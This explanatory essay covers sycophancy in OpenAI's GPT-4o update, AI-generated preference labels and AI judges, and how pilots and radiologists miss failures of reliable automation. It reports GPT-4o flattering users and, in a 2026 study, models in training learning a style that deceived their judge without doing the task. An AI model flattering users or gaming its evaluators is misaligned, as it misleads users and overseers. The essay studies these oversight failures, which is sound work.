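Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention to the testers. But their impression that the model was "slightly off" was vague, and nobody outside the company knows how often they have said the same about harmless updates. If one update in ten had a serious fault, and the testers objected to 90% of the faulty ones and half of the others, an objection would raise the chance of a fault only from 10% to 17%. A company that cancelled every update its testers objected to would cancel five sound ones for each faulty one.

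Even so, 17% would be a good reason to investigate before launching. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the failure was mainly one of measurement, since OpenAI had no way to measure what made the model seem weird. A sycophancy test could have turned the testers' unease into a result that OpenAI could compare with those of earlier versions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. It would probably have caught flattery as broad as GPT-4o's, although the Williams experiment suggests that it could miss a model that flattered only a few users.

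Accounts also differ on how vague the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the testers had identified the fault before launch, and OpenAI had much less excuse for releasing the model.

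Users' public complaints exposed the problem within days, after the A/B test had missed it. These users had noticed a pattern in ChatGPT's behavior and objected to it, which requires more thought than approving of a pleasant answer. Users can be good at finding faults if the company reads what they write as well as counting their ratings.

Testing the changes separately could also miss their combined effect. Suppose correcting a user's false claim gets 50 points of reward and agreeing with it gets 45. One change that adds three points to agreement leaves the correction ahead, but two such changes raise agreement to 51. OpenAI did evaluate the combined changes, but it did not test them for sycophancy.

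It is also unclear how much of the problem came from thumbs ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed only the new reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees who investigated the failure blamed too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. They also report that the March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Either the new reward was not the only cause, or earlier training had already relied on similar signals. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how it shapes its models.

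### User ratings since the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. In the system card for GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, OpenAI reported that sycophancy in early A/B tests was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paid users than with the latest GPT-4o. This improved substantially on the April procedure because OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy directly in live use.

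OpenAI still wanted to use user ratings. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in December 2025 to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. Altman thought the company had mitigated the worst effects. Such feedback also had clear commercial appeal. A person who worked on the model said that the earlier reliance on it had produced a "wow" increase in daily use.

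Mixing user ratings with other training signals may limit the harm without reversing it. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to pick the best from samples of increasing size. Larger samples didn't substantially change the share of disempowering answers picked, so the reward model didn't show the strong preference for them that raw thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage them either.

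Some users continued to prefer GPT-4o long after the rollback. When OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from users who found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. These users could compare it with a newer model, so their preference was probably more considered than a quick thumbs-up. It was stronger evidence of what they liked, but they were no better able to notice a false belief that the model had encouraged.

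## AI-generated preference labels compared with human ones

People who press thumbs-up choose what to rate and usually see only one answer, so a developer who wants to know which of two particular answers is better has to get them compared. Since 2022, developers have increasingly asked a language model to do this instead of a paid rater, then trained on its labels as they would in RLHF. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

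### Sixteen principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the method at Anthropic in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted an assistant that would decline harmful requests and explain why, trained without any human labels for harm. They wrote 16 short principles, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would give.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. It then criticised and rewrote its answer several times, each time using a randomly drawn principle, and Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites. In the second stage, this new model wrote two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model took both answers and one of the principles as input and answered a multiple-choice question about which answer was less harmful. The label was the probability it gave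 to each option, so a close call might be labelled 55% to 45%. Bai and colleagues collected 182,831 of these labels for harmlessness, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both.

People still deliberated in this system, but about the principles rather than individual answers. A badly worded principle could affect about 11,000 labels, compared with one for a rater's mistake. When Bai and colleagues trained the model for too long, it became preachy and answered most hostile prompts by telling people "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

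Paid raters found the finished model less harmful than one trained on human harm labels, at the same level of helpfulness. But the comparison favoured the finished model. Anthropic had collected the human labels by asking for the more harmless answer, which probably taught the older model to be evasive. In the new test, Anthropic told raters to prefer answers that engaged with the request when both were equally harmless. The result is good evidence that a developer can redirect a model faster by editing 16 sentences than by buying new labels, but weaker evidence that the feedback model was better than people at recognising harm.

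### The procedure at Google

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made the missing direct comparison between AI-generated and human preference labels. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. A much larger version of PaLM 2 generated the AI labels.

1. The labeller receives instructions, a post and two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and explains which summary is better.
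2. The software adds this explanation to the prompt and asks for the preferred summary. It records the probability of "1" and of "2", not just the likelier answer.
3. The software repeats both steps with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the results into a soft label, such as 60% to 40%.
4. A reward model learns to reproduce the soft labels, and the rest of the training proceeds as in RLHF.

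The third step averages the labels from both orders because language models tend to favour one position. When the order changed, the large labeller chose the same position 18% of the time, and the smallest PaLM 2 did so 56% of the time. If the labeller gives summary A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, the averaged label is 60%, so some of the position bias becomes uncertainty rather than a confident mistake.

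Lee and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, using an AI labeller to score each new answer from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the labeller assigns to each. An ordinary reward model learns from the original model's answers, so it can become unreliable as training changes how the model writes. Direct scoring avoids this problem. With a small labeller, people preferred the direct version's summaries to the reward-model version's 60% of the time, or 56% after an adjustment for length. On helpful dialogue, training improved the answers even though the labeller and the model in training started as identical copies.

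Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67 at the prices of the time. The AI figure covers two passes through GPT-4. The human figure covers a person reading about 300 words at Google Cloud's annotation rates and excludes the cost of training annotators. At Lambert's 2026 prices, a human label costs at least a hundred times as much as an AI label, up from about eleven times.

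### What "on par" was measured against

Human evaluators compared the finished models with each other and with a baseline that had no reinforcement learning. The adjusted figures below estimate the results if all the answers had been equally long.

| Human judgement | As measured | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to baseline | 73% | 61% |
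| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |

Evaluators had no clear preference between models trained on AI labels and models trained on human labels for summaries and helpfulness, and the AI labels did better on harmlessness. But adjusting for length removes about half of the apparent improvement in summaries over the baseline, because both kinds of label had taught the model to write longer summaries, which evaluators liked. Evaluators could therefore rate the two methods equally even if both had learned the same weakness.

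Lee and colleagues also checked the labels directly and found that the AI labeller chose the same summary as the human rater 78% of the time. An earlier study had estimated that human raters agree with each other 73–77% of the time. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the 78% comes only from pairs on which the human rater was confident, which are probably easier to judge.

Even on identical pairs, an AI labeller could exceed that human agreement rate without judging summaries especially well. Suppose each human rater independently picks the majority's favourite 85% of the time. Two raters will then agree about 75% of the time, while a labeller that picks the favourite 90% of the time will agree with a single rater 78% of the time because it is more consistent. If most raters prefer a fluent summary with an invented detail, the labeller's agreement rate rises when it prefers that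 summary too.

Agreement with people was also a poor guide to which labels would train the better model. On all three tasks, reward models trained on AI labels matched fresh human preferences less often than those trained on human labels (74% against 79% for summaries), but the final models trained using AI labels were as good or better. In another test, a reward model trained on labels without written reasoning matched people 77.9% of the time, while one trained on labels with reasoning and fuller instructions matched them 74.2% of the time. Evaluators still preferred summaries from the model trained with the second reward model in 59% of comparisons.

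These results don't show that the summaries were accurate. Lee and colleagues noticed that the RLHF model sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age that the post never gave, when the RLAIF model did not. But when evaluators scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the two models did not differ significantly.

### When people prefer worse answers

In *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent trained a 13-billion-parameter model on labels from GPT-3.5. Outside evaluators then judged which answers they preferred and, separately, whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful. They preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 58% of the time, counting ties as half, but the number of satisfactory answers fell from 151 to 140 out of 240. The new answers were longer and better organised,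 but some of the added detail was wrong.

GPT-3.5's preference labels agreed with those of human checkers 78% of the time on open questions, 56% on maths problems, and 48% on multiple-choice questions, the last no better than chance. GPT-3.5 tended to reward detail and style even when the answer was wrong.

Li and colleagues fixed much of this by giving the labeller the correct answers. The labeller first sorted responses to maths and multiple-choice questions into right and wrong, and ranked every right response above every wrong one. It then compared the reasoning only among the right ones. Label accuracy rose to 80% for maths and 82% for multiple choice, while the cost per prompt rose from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, compared with more than ¥100 for human annotation. The retrained model gave 156 satisfactory answers. A loss of 11 answers and a gain of five are small differences, but standard benchmarks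 showed the same pattern. After 360 training steps, the average score on four ability tests had dropped from 47 to 39 with the original labels and hadn't dropped with the improved ones.

The better labels took almost no extra work because someone had already worked out the answers. With those answers, the labeller could see faults it couldn't see before. Better labels don't guarantee a better model, though. The share of satisfactory maths answers stayed at 25% throughout, perhaps because the model couldn't solve the other problems however well anyone graded it.

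A label also depends on how the developer words the request. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had a small Llama model accept or reject answers to questions about videos, and changed only the four worked examples in its prompt. When the examples were two acceptances and two rejections, the judge accepted about 55% of 200 answers, close to the human figure of 56.5%. With three acceptances and one rejection, it accepted 86%, and the published counts imply that its catch rate fell to 24%, from somewhere between 54% and 62%. With one acceptance and three rejections, there was no matching drop in acceptances. The size of the effect is uncertain because only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance, and that set also had a different mix of questions. But a developer who wrote it without thinking about the balance would have had a much weaker check, while the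 score would have looked better.

### Whether it helps to make the labeller think

A language model that writes out its reasons before choosing seems to do something like deliberation. In the Google experiments, this raised its agreement with people on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5% with short instructions and from 77.4% to 78.0% with detailed ones. In the two dialogue tasks, it helped by a similar amount with short instructions and hardly at all with detailed ones.

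When Lee and colleagues averaged the verdicts from 16 explanations, agreement with human labels fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. The cause may have been randomness rather than averaging. To get varied explanations, they had to make the labeller choose its words more randomly, and agreement fell further as randomness increased. Averaging four explanations lowered agreement about as much as averaging 16. In one of the more random explanations, the labeller favoured the wrong summary because it mentioned that some kittens had a parasite. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, got a small improvement from averaging five explanations.

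Written reasoning also made Anthropic's labels overconfident. After writing out its reasoning, the feedback model gave its preferred answer a probability near 100%, even when the two answers were close in quality. Bai and colleagues got better results by forcing the probabilities to stay between 40% and 60%. The resulting label shows which answer the model favoured but gives very little information about how much better that answer was.

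Those labellers were ordinary language models told to explain themselves. Newer models have been trained extensively to reason through problems, and they gain more from reasoning, at least on some tasks. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off on three sets of judging tasks. Reasoning helped most with maths and code, where a judge has to check the steps. On safety and factual knowledge it helped little and sometimes hurt, because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Longer reasoning also can't supply facts the judge doesn't know, such as the date a treaty was signed.

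Reasoning can still be a more efficient use of extra computation than other ways of improving a label. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), giving a judge seven worked examples took 4.5 times as much computation as letting it reason, and improved accuracy less than half as much. Reasoning also made the judge's verdicts more consistent in a test of bias towards wordy answers (83% against 74%).

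These tests use fixed sets of answers, but training a model against a judge is a harder test of that judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth. They trained small judges, some with reasoning and some without, to imitate its scores, and then trained other models to get high scores from those judges. The two kinds of judge were fairly close on fixed answers but very different in training. Models trained with the non-reasoning judges got higher and higher scores from them, while the scores they got from the large model began to fall. Models trained with the reasoning judges got high scores from the large model too.

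Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the models had learned a way of writing that deceived the large judge without doing what the user asked, so the result is not strong evidence for deliberation. This style also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for a public benchmark, where a model with only 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judges' instructions already included a rule meant to prevent such tricks. Reasoning had made the small judges agree more closely with the large one, but the models in training found a weakness that both the small and large judges had.

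### Two judges with the same blind spot

Developers often respond to an unreliable judge by adding a second one. Suppose two judges each catch 90% of faulty answers, and the developer discards any answer that either one flags. Then 1% of faulty answers get past both judges if their misses are independent, and 10% if both miss the same ones.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, about 60 of the 1,000 faulty answers in the example would get past both judges.

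Hossain and colleagues express the loss from correlated errors as an effective number of judges, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier models count as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges made from five small open-weight models, with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and count as 3.5. Using frontier models from different providers made little difference, since their errors were about as correlated as those of Google's Gemini models were with each other.

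The frontier judges' errors were much less correlated with the small models' errors, at only 0.07, but the small models made many more errors. A mixed panel of 11 judges got 91.5% of the pairs right by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models on their own.

Some of the apparent errors that judges share may come from mistakes in the reference labels. If 3% of those labels are wrong, three excellent judges will all appear to make the same mistakes on those pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that random labelling errors barely changed the correlation among the ten small-model judges, but those judges were wrong more than a third of the time. A few bad labels could account for much of the apparent error of a judge that is right 92% of the time.

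Models also share errors on questions with verified answers, which avoid much of this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models on one leaderboard of four-option questions were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. It also found that a model acting as a judge tends to underrate models better than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong when it doesn't know them. Using labels from such a judge could hold back a stronger model as well as let a weaker model's errors through.

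Judging with more effort doesn't reliably lead to different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared a cheap specialised judge called Jev with general language models. The general models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. The cause could be overly literal reading, similar training or disagreement among the human raters, and the data can't show which. Shared errors are also hard to find without outside labels. Gorbett and colleagues can detect some by counting contradictions that two models share, but this method misses false beliefs that both models express consistently, because they produce no contradictions.

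### Judges that favour their own work

A judge may also prefer its own answers. Judges often give their own answers higher raw scores, but a strong model's answers may deserve them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten recent models rated their own selections above those of others, while Grok 4.3 and one Qwen model did the opposite. Most of the other judges also rated strong models' selections high and weak models' selections low. After controlling for quality, the study found no significant self-preference.

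*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge's mistakes can also look like self-preference. A model that gets a hard problem wrong is likely to rate its own wrong answer highly, but it may rate the same kind of answer just as highly when it comes from anyone else. The study therefore counts self-preference only when a judge favours its own wrong answer more than it favours a wrong answer from an equally capable model.

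Some studies still find real self-preference in AI judges. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had judges mark answers against lists of criteria and measured self-preference with a ratio that is above 1 when a judge favours itself. Among answers that were equally predictable to the judge, the ratio was 1.48 for code but only 1.03 for health questions. It rose to 1.88 for code that the judge recognised as its own. Longer answers, which are harder to check, also produced more self-preference.

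The right remedy depends on the explanation. If a judge recognises and favours its own style, a developer can use a different model or disguise the author. If the judge can't solve the problem, another model of similar ability will probably judge it wrongly too, like the judge that overlooked corrections to errors it couldn't fix. In both cases, the judge is least likely to catch its own mistakes, which matter most when a model labels data for training a copy of itself.

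### Where developers still pay people

Lambert describes human preference data as "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data as the reverse. Noise is easier to remove than bias. If raters are right 75% of the time and err independently, a majority of nine will be right about 95% of the time. Asking the same model nine times does little to correct a mistake it makes consistently. But human raters also share biases, such as the preference for longer summaries, and adding more raters doesn't remove them.

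He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expect to add human data as the project grows. Some research supports sending difficult comparisons to people and leaving most of the rest to models. NVIDIA has trained models on a mixture of human and AI labels. Developers also need some human labels to find out how often an AI judge is wrong. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

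Developers have also started giving AI judges more specific questions. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, often written by another model. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of its significance. An AI judge can check most of this cheaply and consistently. But only one of the rubric's ten criteria mentions accuracy, so an AI judge could give a good score to five made-up artefacts that a curator would be more likely to notice were fake.

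Lambert says many companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage. They may be buying finer control over a product's behavior or a model's personality, but he says nobody has studied whether human labels provide it. Nor has any study worked out the best balance of human and AI labels for RLHF across a broad range of tasks. Companies' continued spending shows that they expect human labels to be worth the price, but they have published little that would let others check.

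## Pilots and radiologists monitoring reliable machines

Raters who compare answers for training see bad ones all day, but someone who supervises a finished system may see nothing wrong for weeks and then have to notice a single failure. Psychologists studied this kind of work long before language models existed, because automation had left pilots with less to do and more to monitor.

### Twenty minutes at a flight simulator

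Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that automation makes people worse at catching its failures. Forty people flew a computer flight simulation in four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's other systems for malfunctions. Participants had to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

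After about 20 minutes, people monitoring the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring the changing one. But when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The failures were evidently visible, so people who also had to attend to steering and fuel had probably stopped looking for them.

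A test of a reviewer's catch rate can therefore mislead if the reviewer has no other work to do during it. The clerk who clears lease summaries between phone calls might do well on a test without the calls, but that would be weak evidence of how well the clerk does on a normal workday.

The experiment shows that people check a machine less when its performance is steady than when it varies. This isn't evidence that they check a good machine less than a bad one, because the constant group included people whose routine was poor throughout. Perhaps the bad spells reminded people that the routine could fail, and people supervising a product that performs equally well every day get no such reminder.

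### Complacency and automation bias

The participants in the simulator showed automation complacency, which means checking a machine less when it has usually been right. For example, a complacent pilot might never look at the fuel gauge. Automation bias means following a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, such as believing the computer after seeing that the fuel gauge contradicts it.

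Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, when someone does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when someone acts on the machine's bad advice. The review treats complacency and bias as overlapping effects in which attention plays a central part. They can be hard to tell apart, since a person may follow bad advice partly because she barely glanced at the evidence against it.

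Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. After a missed fault, telling reviewers to be more careful or having a second person look at the same screen is therefore unlikely to help much.

### Why people miss rare faults

Checking also gets worse when there is seldom anything to find. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues drew attention to it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Just making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40% or more, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

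The best evidence from real work comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of cancers in the workload only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in one sitting of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

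The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half the images showed cancer. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference was not statistically significant. By these figures, an all-clear multiplied the odds of cancer by 0.38 in the clinic and by 0.16 in the laboratory.

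The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues note that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the images came from real patients, so motivation is unlikely to explain why they did worse there.

Most of the research attributes the effect to a shift in the threshold at which people object. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became much more willing to answer that nothing was there. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The shift was not significantly smaller among professionals than among novices. Its size is less certain, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include.

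A change of threshold may not fully explain the hospital results. If noise is bell-shaped, as is usually assumed, relaxing the threshold enough to raise false alarms from 20% to 27% would have cut misses only from 30% to about 23%. This estimate is rough, since there were only 50 cancers and 50 normal images, but it allows for other causes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many such misses are hasty responses that people can correct if the task lets them. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, a 2026 paper, proposes instead that people's minds wander when there is little to find, in which case letting them undo a response would not help. Other attempts to reduce the effect have often failed, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), which tests planting targets for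 people to find.

Caruso and colleagues also found that telling people after each item whether they had been right made the shift larger. When faults are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was no fault, so people probably learn to expect none. A reviewer who keeps hearing that her approvals turned out fine may likewise raise her threshold for objecting. In a simulated mammography task that Caruso and colleagues cite, feedback that exaggerated people's misses instead made them too ready to flag a problem.

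Whether a reviewer catches a fault depends on how rare that kind of fault is, as well as how rare faults are in general. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap. A reviewer's overall catch rate mostly reflects the common faults, so it could be excellent even if she misses most of the unusual ones.

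Improving a machine can therefore weaken human oversight of it. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its cases wrong and a reviewer catches 88% of the errors, as the radiologists did in the laboratory. Out of 10,000 cases, 120 errors get through. The developer then cuts the system's error rate to 1%, but the reviewer's catch rate falls to the 70% seen in the clinic, so 30 errors get through. That is a fourfold drop, although the system's own errors fell tenfold. If a bad update then returns the system to its old error rate before the reviewer adjusts, 300 errors will get through, more than twice as many as when everyone knew the system was unreliable. Programmers who approve a coding agent's commands all day work under much the same conditions.

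### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Radiologists now often read images with an AI system's opinion beside them, so automation bias can add to the prevalence effect. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

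| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they were still wrong more than half the time.

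These rates suggest how much a radiologist's agreement adds to the AI's opinion. Inexperienced readers agreed with 79.7% of correct suggestions and gave a wrong category for 80.2% of the images with wrong suggestions. If that wrong category was always the one the AI had suggested, they agreed with the AI about equally often whether it was right or wrong, and their agreement would be no evidence that it was right. Very experienced readers agreed with at most 54.5% of the wrong suggestions, so their agreement multiplied the odds that a suggestion was correct by at least 1.5. A factor of 1.5 would be weak evidence from someone with years of practice who examined each image.

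The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the results show how radiologists respond to what they believe is algorithmic advice, not how they work with a tool they use every day. The experiment also had no readings without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made alone.

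Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham made that comparison in a study published in July 2026. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted the mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. A conference abstract from the same group, Taib, Partridge and colleagues' *Automation bias in action*, describes ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience. Of the cancers that the tool failed to mark, the median reader caught 71% without AI and 39% with it.

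The team also tracked the readers' eyes. On the cancers that the tool had missed, readers fixated slightly less often with AI (0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds, compared with 0.56). These changes are small compared with the drop in the catch rate, which fell by nearly half. Readers may have skipped the area containing the cancer, which an average over the whole image would hide. Or they may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the tool hadn't marked it, and viewing times wouldn't show that.

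The tool's false alarms did less harm. Of the normal images that the tool had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it, although the tool had marked three areas. The tool had given those areas low suspicion scores of 10–35%, which may have reassured the readers.

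Experience may protect people better against false alarms than against missing ones, because a false alarm directs an expert to a particular spot where she can use what she knows, and a missing alarm gives her no such spot to examine. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers rated brain scans with and without marks from an AI tool that had mistaken harmless features for aneurysms. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them, while very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't rule out a modest effect on experts.

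A tool that has this effect can still make readers better overall. Suppose it marks nine in ten cancers, and readers' catch rate falls by 32 points on the one in ten it misses. That lowers their catch rate across all cancers by 3.2 points. If the marks raise the catch rate on the other nine-tenths by 3.6 points, the two effects roughly cancel out. Chen's team included many of the tool's mistakes in its test, 28 of the 60 cases, so the test measured the harm of relying on AI much better than the benefit.

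### The Swedish screening trial

A large Swedish trial, MASAI, measured both. In traditional screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and Lund University notes that such specialists are in short supply. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a commercial system scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

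Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women compared with 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. False alarms did not rise significantly.

Some small cancers might never have caused harm, so finding more cancers doesn't establish that screening missed fewer dangerous ones. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Chance could easily explain that difference of about 11 women in total. The trial had set out to show that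 AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial narrowly met that standard.

The catch rate rose from 73.8% in the control group to 80.5% in the AI group. The cancer counts give nearly the same rates, since screening found 6.4 of 7.95 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 of 6.76 in the control group. The rest were interval cancers, which were found after screening. About two-thirds of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening, and about a third from the drop in interval cancers. The higher catch rate would overstate the benefit if many of the additional cancers were harmless, but the details suggest that most were not. The catch rate rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and the expert panel notes that most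 of the additional cancers were small and invasive.

Some of the gain may come from the prevalence effect working in the radiologists' favour. The retrospective comparison of AI versions found that the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of screen-detected cancers. If the top score covers a tenth of all examinations, and there are 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, about one in 18 top-scored examinations would show cancer, which is common enough to keep readers alert. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the rest would, and a single radiologist would read them after seeing a reassuring score. Complacency should do the most damage among these lower-scored examinations, and the trial would have recorded much of that damage as interval cancers.

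The AI system also seems to make partly different mistakes from people. In the same comparison, it gave the top score to 45% of interval cancers, which human readers had not acted on at screening. As with two AI judges, a second check is more useful when its mistakes are independent of the first's.

MASAI justified reducing human reading because it checked the radiologists' approvals against independent evidence. A missed cancer usually grows until someone finds it, and the control group showed how many missed cancers to expect without AI. Most work done by AI systems has neither check. Nobody may ever discover that a summary left out a break clause, and few companies keep a random group of customers on the old procedure for two years.

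The evidence also applies to a particular version of the software. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected but did no better on interval cancers. This suggests that it is at least as good, but that finding did not come from the trial. The trial took more than four years from the first woman enrolled to the published result, while developers of language models replace them within months.

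### Whether checking less is a mistake

One objection to calling any of this complacency is that people are right to check a reliable machine less, because attention is limited and time spent confirming correct work can't be spent on anything else. Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 70% of faults, and a missed fault takes ten hours to repair. Checking saves time overall if the machine is wrong more than about once in 210 cases. If it is wrong once in 50, each check saves more than eight minutes of repair time on average. If it is wrong once in 1,000, each check saves only 25 seconds of repair time, so a sensible reviewer would spend the two minutes on something else.

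Evans and colleagues partly accept this argument. They think it is usually wise to doubt an apparent sighting of something very rare, such as a flying saucer. There is also direct evidence that looking less can work well. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately.

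The calculation depends on knowing how often the machine fails, and a reviewer who has stopped checking may not notice when that rate changes. It also depends on who is harmed by a mistake, since the reviewer spends the two minutes checking but someone else may lose the ten hours or have the untreated cancer. The people in the simulator whose automation was consistently poor had every reason to keep checking. If they became complacent along with the rest of their group, as the comparison suggests, they were not simply calculating how much attention the routine deserved.

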